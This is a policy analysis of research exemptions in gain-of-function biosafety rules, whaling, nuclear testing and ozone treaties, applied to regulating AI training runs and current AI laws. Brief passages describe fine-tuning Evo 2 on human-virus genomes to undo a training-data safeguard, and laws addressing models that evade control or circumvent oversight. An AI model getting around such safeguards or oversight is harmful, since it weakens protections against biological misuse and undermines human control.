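The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, first issued its Guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976. The technique, which joins genetic material from different sources, was new, and scientists themselves had called for caution. An institution that accepts NIH money for recombinant DNA work must apply the Guidelines to all its work of this kind, including projects that someone else pays for.

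The NIH Guidelines sort experiments by the review they need. A few require NIH's approval, such as giving a microbe resistance to an important drug when the microbe is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. Most experiments with disease-causing agents, or with more than ten litres of culture, need prior approval from the institution's biosafety committee. For some lower-risk experiments, the scientist only has to notify the committee by the time work begins. Others are exempt, including work on DNA that stays outside living cells and much routine cloning in standard laboratory strains of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*.

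A scientist can usually apply these exemptions by checking the organism, the inserted gene and the volume, without considering anyone's motives. The list could shrink as well as grow. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as evidence accumulated that ordinary cloning was less dangerous than people had feared.

In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy that would also cover unmodified human pathogens, toxins and prions, but not genetically modified plants. Unlike the current Guidelines, the policy would let one committee member or a small group approve specified low-risk work, such as experiments with well-characterised cell lines, on behalf of the whole committee. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the aim as covering all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research. The draft was still under consideration in late November 2026.

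Other rules address experiments whose results someone could misuse. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans. The US government responded in March 2012 with a policy on "dual use research of concern". Stony Brook University's *DGoF Frequently Asked Questions* lists the 15 agents and toxins the policy covered, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu.

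Work on a listed agent came under review if it might have one of seven effects. These were making the agent more harmful, defeating immunity or vaccines, making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect, helping it spread, changing which hosts it infects, making a population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct agent. Reviewers then judged whether someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm. A project had to meet all three conditions to count, which kept the number of cases small. It also left gaps, because the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not among the 15 listed agents.

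### The pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause applied to experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. An agency head could grant an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

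The pause affected 21 projects already under way, and NIH granted exceptions to ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS work aimed to develop infected mice for testing treatments. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists had to adapt the virus or the mice, and adapting the virus could count as making it more dangerous to mammals. NIH exempted almost half the projects, which suggests that the pause's wording covered much more than the experiments that had caused alarm.

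NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new framework introduced review by a federal panel for proposals likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The panel could review only projects that a funding agency had first identified as meeting this definition, and it reviewed three in its first several years. NIH did not refer an EcoHealth Alliance grant for coronavirus research, which included work in Wuhan, because it judged that the experiments fell outside the definition. Critics disputed that judgement after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

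### From the 2024 policy to a funding ban

The government published a wider policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later, that merged the dual-use and pandemic rules. COGR, an association of research institutions, said the policy vastly expanded the agents and types of experiment that needed review, and objected to the burden on researchers and their review committees. The policy left oversight of purely computational work voluntary, but institutions could set stricter rules. In *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), VAI, a biomedical institute in Michigan, requires prior approval for computer-only research on certain pathogens if the researcher can reasonably anticipate one of nine listed outcomes.

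The policy took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which required the policy to be replaced within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. As PolicyRisk notes, the order also called for a strategy, due within 180 days, on research that receives no federal funding.

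The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent that can cause harm, including agents that attack crops or livestock. Its seven outcomes are close to those of 2012. One difference is that the 2012 text covered experiments that defeat immunity only if they had no clinical or agricultural justification, and the new text omits that qualification.

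The policy distinguishes two categories:

- Dangerous gain-of-function research seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving a listed outcome, and could have significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund it at all.
- Potential dangerous gain-of-function research "could potentially" lead to such an outcome and such consequences. Agencies may fund it after an independent federal body has reviewed it and found that it does not belong in the prohibited category.

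Unlike the ocean rules, this policy offers no permit for the prohibited activity, whatever its scientific merit. Researchers' plans must show how they will change the experiment to keep it outside the prohibited category. Federal reviewers should normally finish within 90 days. They have 30 days or less for work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, but the ban still applies to that work.

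The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has designated as being of concern. The exemption expressly covers developing computational models and using them to design new biological agents, but the policy applies once someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. Training an AI model on viral genomes is therefore outside the funding ban, even if the finished model could help design a pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlights the accompanying plan for a government group to monitor AI in biology.

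### Objections and replies

The policy relies heavily on scientists to classify their own work. Before applying for money, the lead investigator must attest in writing whether a project falls into either category, and the institution must certify the attestation. An investigator who answers yes faces further paperwork and perhaps a refusal. To enforce the policy, funding agencies check the attestations, and the federal review body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative ones each year, though this is a maximum and it could audit very few. An institution can lose its grants over a deliberately false answer, and *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) points out that it may also face claims under the law against defrauding the government.

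Self-classification is harder when the categories are unclear. Baer, a lawyer who advises research institutions, asks how agencies will tell a "substantial risk" of an outcome from the mere potential for it. Under the policy, a project has potential if relevant experts would expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no figure for either term. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so two panels could agree about an experiment's likely result and still classify it differently. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria for the prohibited category.

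Supporters see the lack of a pathogen list as an advantage. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a group that campaigns against risky experiments, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) calls case-by-case review of borderline work excellent because no number of lists could cover everything biology might produce. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR, the federal agency responsible for health emergencies, instead presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The new standard covers more agents, but a scientist could check the old list of 15 in a minute, whereas predicting an experiment's consequences takes expert judgement.

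Some specialists fear that the restrictions will weaken preparations for the next pandemic (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Infection Control Today, 2026). ASPR replies that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Even so, the penalties fall mainly on those who report too little, so a cautious university may send harmless projects for review or advise its scientists to choose another topic.

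By late November 2026, projects that NIH flagged after the 2025 order had waited well over a year for a procedure to determine whether the work was allowed. They were to stay suspended, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), until the agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. The policy gives two deadlines for guidance, 180 days in one section and 120 in another, and NIH works to the shorter, which expired on 17 November 2026. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the flagged projects as paused.

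Privately funded research is only partly covered. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must check all their projects for covered work and report it each year, even if a company or charity pays for it. Institutions without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for funding. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a new statute, and further measures are left to a working group. The government can argue that it can do no more through grants, but unless another law forbids it, a private laboratory can still legally perform an experiment that would cause a university to lose its funding.

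### Consequences for a list of training runs

An AI treaty could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention by banning training for prohibited purposes in general terms and using a compute threshold to determine which runs developers must declare and inspectors may examine. A new method that needed less compute might escape routine inspection, but using it for a prohibited purpose would still be illegal. The treaty's members could also take two years to amend the list without leaving a gap in the ban. A treaty that forbids only listed runs, or only listed kinds of AI research, lacks that protection.

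However, a purpose test would achieve less for AI than for chemicals. Someone who makes a nerve agent for an attack intends harm, whereas much of the concern about frontier training is that a model might cause or enable harm its developer never wanted. A developer with an honest scientific purpose would pass the test. To cover that case, a drafter would have to regulate likely results, as the American policy does. The problem Baer describes would then be worse for AI, because developers have less evidence for predicting results than virologists, who can sometimes predict a mutation's effects from earlier work on related viruses.

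Quantity is also better evidence of purpose in chemistry than in AI training. Research needs grams of nerve agent and an army needs tonnes, so the amount helps an inspector judge the intended use. The amount of compute in a training run does not indicate its purpose in this way, but tiers like those for Schedule 1 chemicals could still determine how much supervision a run receives.

Small additional steps can matter in AI as they do in biology. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data as a precaution. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers fine-tuned the model on data from 110 such viruses. The fine-tuned model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. A list that named only the original pre-training would not have covered the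 fine-tuning that undid the safeguard.

Regulators who list a specific step have to consider what the entry reveals. Listing the Novichok families revealed less than it might have, because Mirzayanov had already published structures. If a list named a little-known training method that makes small runs dangerous, developers could learn from it which method to try. A compute threshold alone doesn't reveal a method, which is one argument for leaving method descriptions out of the public list and having a technical body keep them confidential. Developers would then need a way to ask whether their own method was on the confidential list.

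The suspended American projects show why timing matters. If a government bans training runs before it has appointed assessors and published criteria, the ban is in practice a moratorium, even if the law provides for permits. The government could avoid this by delaying the ban until the review body is accepting applications, or by letting runs below a higher interim threshold continue until then.

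Grant conditions would be a poor substitute for legislation in AI. They work fairly well for academic virology because so many laboratories depend on federal money. Similar conditions on public AI research funding would restrict universities but not most frontier training, which companies pay for.

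## Research exceptions in whaling, nuclear testing and ozone rules

Governments have relied for decades on exceptions for science or peaceful use in the rules on whaling, nuclear testing and ozone protection, so there is far more evidence about these exceptions than about the ocean fertilisation assessment. The whaling convention lets each government decide whether to allow whaling for research, and Japan used this exception to hunt whales in the Antarctic for 31 seasons after it accepted a ban on commercial whaling.

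### Article VIII of the whaling convention

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling sets catch limits in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-quarters vote. An amendment binds every member that does not object. In 1982 the Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the mid-1980s.

Article VIII of the whaling convention lets any government give its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and decide how many they may kill. Whales killed under these permits are exempt from the rest of the convention. The drafters took this wording from a 1937 agreement, made when commercial whaling was legal and few people had a reason to pass it off as research. After the moratorium on commercial whaling began, a member that had accepted it could hunt only under Article VIII or under separate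 rules for aboriginal communities.

Governments must report the permits they issue, and since 1979 they have had to send proposed permits to the Commission's Scientific Committee before issuing them. The Committee can comment on a proposed permit but cannot block it, and when its members disagree, it usually does not adopt even the majority's view. Article VIII requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable and lets the government decide how the proceeds are used, so a research programme may sell the meat.

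Iceland used the research exception first. It killed about 90 whales a year under special permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a campaign report by the Environmental Investigation Agency. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992.

Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began a research programme called JARPA the following season. Over 18 years JARPA killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. Its successor, JARPA II, started in 2005 with no end date. Its annual targets were 850 minke whales, plus or minus 10 percent, and 50 each of the much larger fin and humpback whales. Japan issued the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that the government subsidised and supervised.

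### Australia v. Japan

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a case Australia brought against Japan in 2010, the International Court of Justice applied a two-part test to whaling under a special permit. The programme must involve scientific research, and its design and implementation, including the killing of whales, must be reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The government that issued the permit must explain the objective basis for its decision, because whether a hunt is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

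The Court declined to define science. Australia had proposed four criteria: a defined question, appropriate methods, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court said these described good research rather than what the treaty meant by the term. It also refused to rank Japan's objectives by merit or to ask whether the programme was the best way of meeting them. Neither meat sales nor mixed motives among officials disqualified a programme, but they could not justify killing more whales than the research needed.

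JARPA II easily met the requirement that it involve research, since scientists collected and analysed data systematically. The rest of the case concerned the number of whales killed. Some of the data, such as stomach contents, could come only from dead whales, so the Court did not object to killing as such. But Japan had accepted that it should give due regard to the Commission's requests to consider non-lethal methods, and the Court found no evidence that it had studied those methods. When a judge asked for its analysis, Japan cited a single page from 1997 that summarised a disagreement within the Scientific Committee and an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme.

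The sample sizes were also hard to explain. JARPA II roughly doubled the minke catch although its aims overlapped considerably with JARPA's. A study needs a larger annual catch if it has to detect a change sooner. Japan used a six-year period for minke whales and a twelve-year period for fin and humpback whales. It gave the Court inconsistent reasons for the difference, and its own expert witness called the six-year period "arbitrary". By Japan's own calculations, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year were too few to produce reliable results even after twelve years. An expert called by Australia testified that a smaller minke catch would give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute this.

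The catches bore little relation to the plan:

| Species | Annual target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10 percent | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after the same two years with a target of zero | None |

Japan blamed its small catch on a fire aboard its factory ship and sabotage by the campaign group Sea Shepherd. It had spared the humpbacks at the request of the Commission's chair, and the ship could not haul large fin whales aboard. Japan also argued that a smaller catch could still give useful results if the research ran longer or accepted less precision. That argument damaged its case, because the Court reasoned that if 450 whales were enough, the target of 850 was probably larger than the research required.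 Japan had also kept citing competition between the three species to justify killing so many minke whales, while killing almost none of the other two.

JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales by then. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, which used data from nine whales and did not address its objectives. The judges noted that in 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat.

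By twelve votes to four, the Court found that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II. By thirteen votes to three, it also found that Japan had followed the rules for submitting its plan to the Scientific Committee for review.

### The dissents

The four dissenting judges objected mainly to the Court's reasonableness test. Judge Owada, from Japan, argued that the convention lets the government issuing the permit choose the research design, and that the Court should have presumed good faith and left Australia to prove the programme unreasonable. Judge Abraham thought that a series of doubts could not justify a finding against Japan unless the aims and the means were manifestly mismatched. Judge Bennouna complained that the Court had not shown JARPA II to be commercial, although two of the three rules it found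 Japan had broken refer only to commercial whaling. Judge Yusuf found no basis for the test in the convention, and pointed out that the Scientific Committee had recommended using some of the programme's data.

Owada also argued that judges cannot assess a research design without doing science themselves. This is partly right, because the Court did weigh expert evidence on statistics. But many of the decisive findings required no scientific expertise, such as the gap between Japan's targets and its catches, and its lack of any study of non-lethal methods. His point about the burden of proof is stronger in a dispute between states. It applies less well to a permit system, where the applicant holds most of the relevant records and can reasonably be asked to produce them.

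### Japan's next programme

The judgment applied to a single programme. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, notes that the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the convention's requirements. The Institute of Cetacean Research designed a replacement with the judgment in mind. Its *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)* lists the changes, which include tests of non-lethal techniques, a more transparent calculation of sample sizes, a plan for missed targets, and a fixed term of twelve seasons. The new target was 333 minke whales a year.

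In 2015 an expert panel reviewed Japan's proposal for the Scientific Committee and found that it did "not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction*, but the panel could not block the proposal. Before the first hunt began, the Government of Japan (2015) excluded disputes about research on living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Such disputes would come under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own procedures. In 2016 the International Whaling Commission adopted a resolution to improve the review of special permits, but its resolutions are not binding.

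Japan caught exactly 333 whales in each of the next four seasons, about 60 percent below the old target but more than three times the 2012–13 catch. Matching the catch to the plan removed one of the Court's objections, but it did not show that the research required killing 333 whales.

In December 2018 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) announced that Japan would leave the convention, resume commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and stop killing whales in the Antarctic. The Scientific Committee never reviewed the results of the shortened programme. Japanese researchers still study Antarctic whales, and the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* lists a later series of surveys there. This weakens the case that Antarctic research had always depended on killing hundreds of whales a year, although surveys cannot collect all the data that researchers could get from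 dead whales.

### A threshold for nuclear tests

Negotiators of nuclear treaties faced a claim of peaceful purpose that was even harder to assess. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids them to test nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Like a compute threshold, the 150-kiloton cap needed a reliable method of measurement.

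Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant underground explosion from the strength of its seismic waves. The seismic magnitude rises roughly with the logarithm of the yield:

magnitude ≈ a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the local geology. Rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the harder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same size registered about 0.35 of a magnitude unit higher in Kazakhstan. Anyone who applied the Nevada constant to a Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have calculated about 440 kilotons, which is 150 × 10^(0.35/0.75).

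Early American estimates relied heavily on data from Nevada and put several Soviet tests well over the limit. Officials revised their method more than once, but the Reagan administration still accused the Soviet Union of likely violations in the 1980s. Many seismologists disagreed. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

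The treaty required the two governments to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, but only after ratification. This information would have helped settle the argument, but the United States would not ratify without better measurements. Ratification was also delayed because President Carter preferred to negotiate a complete ban. Meanwhile, both governments said they would respect the limit. They had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

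In 1988 each country let the other's technicians measure an explosion at its test site. To estimate the yield, they lowered a cable into a hole near the device and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. New protocols in 1990 gave each side the right to take such measurements whenever the other planned a test above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed and several weeks after the last Soviet test.

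### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Both countries had also tried nuclear explosives in civil engineering. The United States carried out 27 such tests before it gave up. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120 peaceful explosions for purposes that included mapping deep layers of rock, creating underground storage and putting out burning gas wells. An explosion that moves earth can also test a weapon design, so an unlimited exception would have allowed either side to test large weapons and describe the tests as engineering.

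The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 capped each explosion at 150 kilotons, the same limit the Threshold Test Ban Treaty set for weapon tests, so calling a weapon test peaceful did not allow a larger explosion. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could identify each one and measure its yield. The threshold treaty covered explosions at declared weapon test sites and the 1976 treaty covered those anywhere else, so nobody had to establish a motive.

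India had shown what could happen without such an arrangement. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives for any purpose. It had joined the 1963 treaty, but that permitted underground explosions. No international body had the authority to judge India's claim. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and supplier countries tightened their export rules. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, said that the device had been a bomb.

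The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, bans nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion". During the negotiations, China asked for an exception for peaceful explosions but settled for a clause that lets a future review conference consider one, only by consensus and only if the arrangements rule out military benefits. Ruling out those benefits would be very hard, because even an explosion set off purely for engineering provides information that weapon designers can use. The treaty leaves other research methods open. Scientists can still run computer simulations, and the nuclear powers consider laser fusion experiments to be permitted.

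### The laboratory exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 lists chemicals that damage the ozone layer and phases out their production and consumption. Developed countries had until 1996 to stop making carbon tetrachloride, a solvent, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists needed small amounts of these substances to calibrate instruments, extract pollutants from samples and run reactions.

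Governments that wanted CFCs for asthma inhalers after the deadline had to nominate a quantity and obtain approval from the other parties. For laboratory and analytical uses, the parties agreed in 1994 on a general exemption that needed no application. They attached three conditions:

- The chemicals must be very pure, at least 99.5 percent for carbon tetrachloride and the common CFCs.
- Suppliers must sell them in re-closable containers or high-pressure cylinders smaller than three litres, or in glass ampoules of 10 millilitres or less. The label must restrict the contents to laboratory use and tell users to recycle or destroy what is left over.
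- Governments must report each year how much was produced, how pure it was, which procedure required it, and what progress there had been towards replacing it.

A dishonest buyer could still put laboratory CFCs in a refrigerator, but filling many refrigerators from small bottles of high-purity chemicals would be expensive and conspicuous. The packaging therefore discourages misuse without anyone having to investigate buyers' motives.

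The parties first granted the exemption for limited periods and removed uses from it over time. In 1995 they excluded activities that merely happened to take place in laboratories, such as cooling equipment and cleaning electronic components. In 1999 they agreed to end the exemption from 2002 for three more uses: measuring oil and grease in water, testing tar in road surfaces, and forensic fingerprinting. By then, American regulators had approved hexane, which does not damage the ozone layer, for measuring oil and grease. In 2007 the parties removed a test for organic matter in coal.

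Laboratories were sometimes slow to replace a solvent even when another one worked, because official test standards required the old one. In 2019 the parties made the remaining exemption indefinite, although they can still review it.

The Protocol has no inspectors, and governments report their own figures, but scientists can independently detect large violations by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. The source was probably the manufacture of insulating foam. Air measurements can reveal illegal production on that scale, but they cannot show whether a bottle sold for laboratory use reached a laboratory.

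### Deciding and checking

| Exception | Who decides | Standard | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling for research | The permit holder's government | Research whose design and implementation are reasonable for its stated aims | Plans, catches and publications |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions under the 1976 treaty | The country that carries them out | Location, and the same cap per explosion as for weapon tests | Location and yield |
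| Laboratory use of ozone-depleting chemicals | All parties together, by category of use | Permitted use, purity and container size | Packaging, reported quantities and large emissions |

Of the three regimes, whaling had the loosest control over who decides what counts as research, and its standard took the longest to apply. A court first ruled on Japan's Antarctic permits in 2014, and could do so only because Japan had accepted its jurisdiction. An AI treaty that let each government certify its own companies' training runs as research would invite the same problems, especially if those companies were important to the national economy.

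The reasonableness test would suit training runs well. An applicant could state a research question, explain why it needs a given amount of compute, and later report how much it used and what it published. The assessor would not have to define science or determine the applicant's motives. But applicants can learn to write plans that pass, as the expert panel's doubts about Japan's redesigned programme suggest. The assessor would therefore need the power to refuse a well-presented plan that did not justify the compute it requested. The Scientific Committee never had an equivalent power over whaling plans.

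An equal cap for research and commercial training would remove the incentive to label commercial training as research, as the 1976 treaty removed the incentive to label weapons tests as peaceful explosions. But it would also prohibit the large research runs that an exemption is supposed to allow. Countries would need to agree from the start on how to measure training, or a dispute over measurement could delay ratification, as the dispute over measuring explosive yield did.

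The ozone conditions are harder to copy, because limiting a trained model's size would not prevent commercial use the way supplying a chemical in small bottles can. Removing permitted uses one by one would be easier to copy. An AI treaty could list the kinds of experiment that justify a large training run, and a technical panel could remove each one once researchers could do it with a smaller or existing model.

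## How current AI rules and company pauses define the regulated activity

None of the rules in the table below bans a training run because of its size. The European Union and three American states use training compute to decide which models or developers a law covers, but most of the resulting duties concern what the developer does with the model after training. The newest US federal rule regulates the supply of chips. Training stopped only when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026, and neither company described the paused work in FLOP.

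| Instrument | Regulated act | Threshold | What it triggers | Research exemption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The same | The same |
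| California SB 53 | Deploying a frontier model or using it internally | 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, reports to the state | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | The same | Similar duties, plus a filed disclosure statement | Accredited colleges in the state, for academic research; Empire AI | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
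| Illinois SB 315 | Deploying a frontier model or using it internally | The same | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit | None in the main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| US Commerce Department rule on remote access | Supplying chips to foreign data centres that serve certain companies | 12 million units of chip performance, about 760 H100-equivalents | Export licence | None; recommender systems are exempt | In effect since 19 November 2026 |
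| US Executive Order 14110 | Training large models or owning large chip clusters | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Reports to the federal government | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI diffusion rule | Exporting chips and unpublished model parameters | 10^26 operations for the parameters | Export licence | None for research; published models were exempt | Rescinded in November 2026 |

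### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, once a company places them on the European market. The Act gives no compute figure for this category. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model above that threshold does not count if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

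A second tier covers models that may pose systemic risk. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that used less compute. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold, whereas Trinity Large, at 1.3 × 10^24, has to meet only the lighter duties unless the Commission designates it.

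The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage before the articles, this includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. That answers a question Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about the Californian threshold, but Erben and colleagues still thought the term needed clarification because developers increasingly mix these stages. Article 51(3) lets the Commission update the threshold without new legislation, although Parliament or the Council can object. Erben and colleagues would use that power to keep the threshold limited to roughly the ten to twenty most advanced models.

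Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which hardly any outside developer will reach. Even post-training on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which used about a quarter as much compute as the earlier stages, would not make another company the provider of a model it modified. If the original training compute is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold.

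The one-third rule leaves out nearly all academic fine-tuning. It also leaves out small training runs that remove a safeguard, such as the fine-tuning of Evo 2 on human viruses.

Two provisions exclude research from the Act, and neither requires an application. Article 2(6) covers models and systems that a developer creates and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, so the word "sole" is the main limit on this exclusion. If a spin-off company sells a university's model, research is no longer the model's only purpose.

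Article 2(8) is broader. It excludes all research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market or enters service, regardless of who does the work or why. Only testing in real-world conditions remains covered. A company that intends to sell a model is therefore about as free during development as a university that intends to study one. The London Protocol takes almost the opposite approach to ocean fertilisation, since a commercial motive can disqualify an experiment before it starts.

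The Commission's guidelines narrow this freedom somewhat. They treat a model's life cycle as starting with its large pre-training run, and they expect providers of models with systemic risk to assess those risks throughout. Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, and the provider may know this before training ends. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit the resources for pre-training. These early duties are compatible with Article 2(8) if they apply only to developers that plan to market the model. The Commission would then learn about most commercial runs in advance but could not refuse one.

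The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

### Models that never leave the developer

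If a company trains a model far above 10^25 FLOP and never offers it to anyone else, whether the AI Act covers that model depends largely on recital 97. The recital exempts a company's own model from the duties for general-purpose models if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Courts use recitals to interpret the Act, but recitals do not create obligations by themselves.

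A model that a company trains, measures and deletes clearly falls outside the Act. A model that only the company's own scientists use, to study how such models behave, very probably does too. But the recital would not exempt a model that the company uses to choose between job applicants, because that use affects the applicants' rights.

The recital is hard to apply to a model that writes software or designs experiments for a company's next commercial product. The company could argue that its engineers could have done the same work, so the model was not essential. The Commission could reply that the product would not exist in its present form without the model. The recital does not settle this question, which matters more as developers use their models for more of their research. If the internal model generates training data for the product, the compute used to generate that data counts towards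 the product's total, but the internal model itself may still fall outside the rules.

A developer can therefore avoid the Act's duties for models by keeping its most capable model in-house and not selling it. For most models, the lost revenue is enough of a deterrent to make this gap tolerable. But it does not prevent the kind of accidents during training and testing that caused the company pauses of 2026.

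### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law from a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

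The definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute, so a developer can qualify as soon as training starts, but few duties begin then. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and must publish a report summarising their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents include help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model evading control.

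Smaller frontier developers have far fewer duties. Their deployment reports need only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the AI Act does. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. These duties apply even if a company keeps its model in-house, though it then doesn't have to produce the deployment report.

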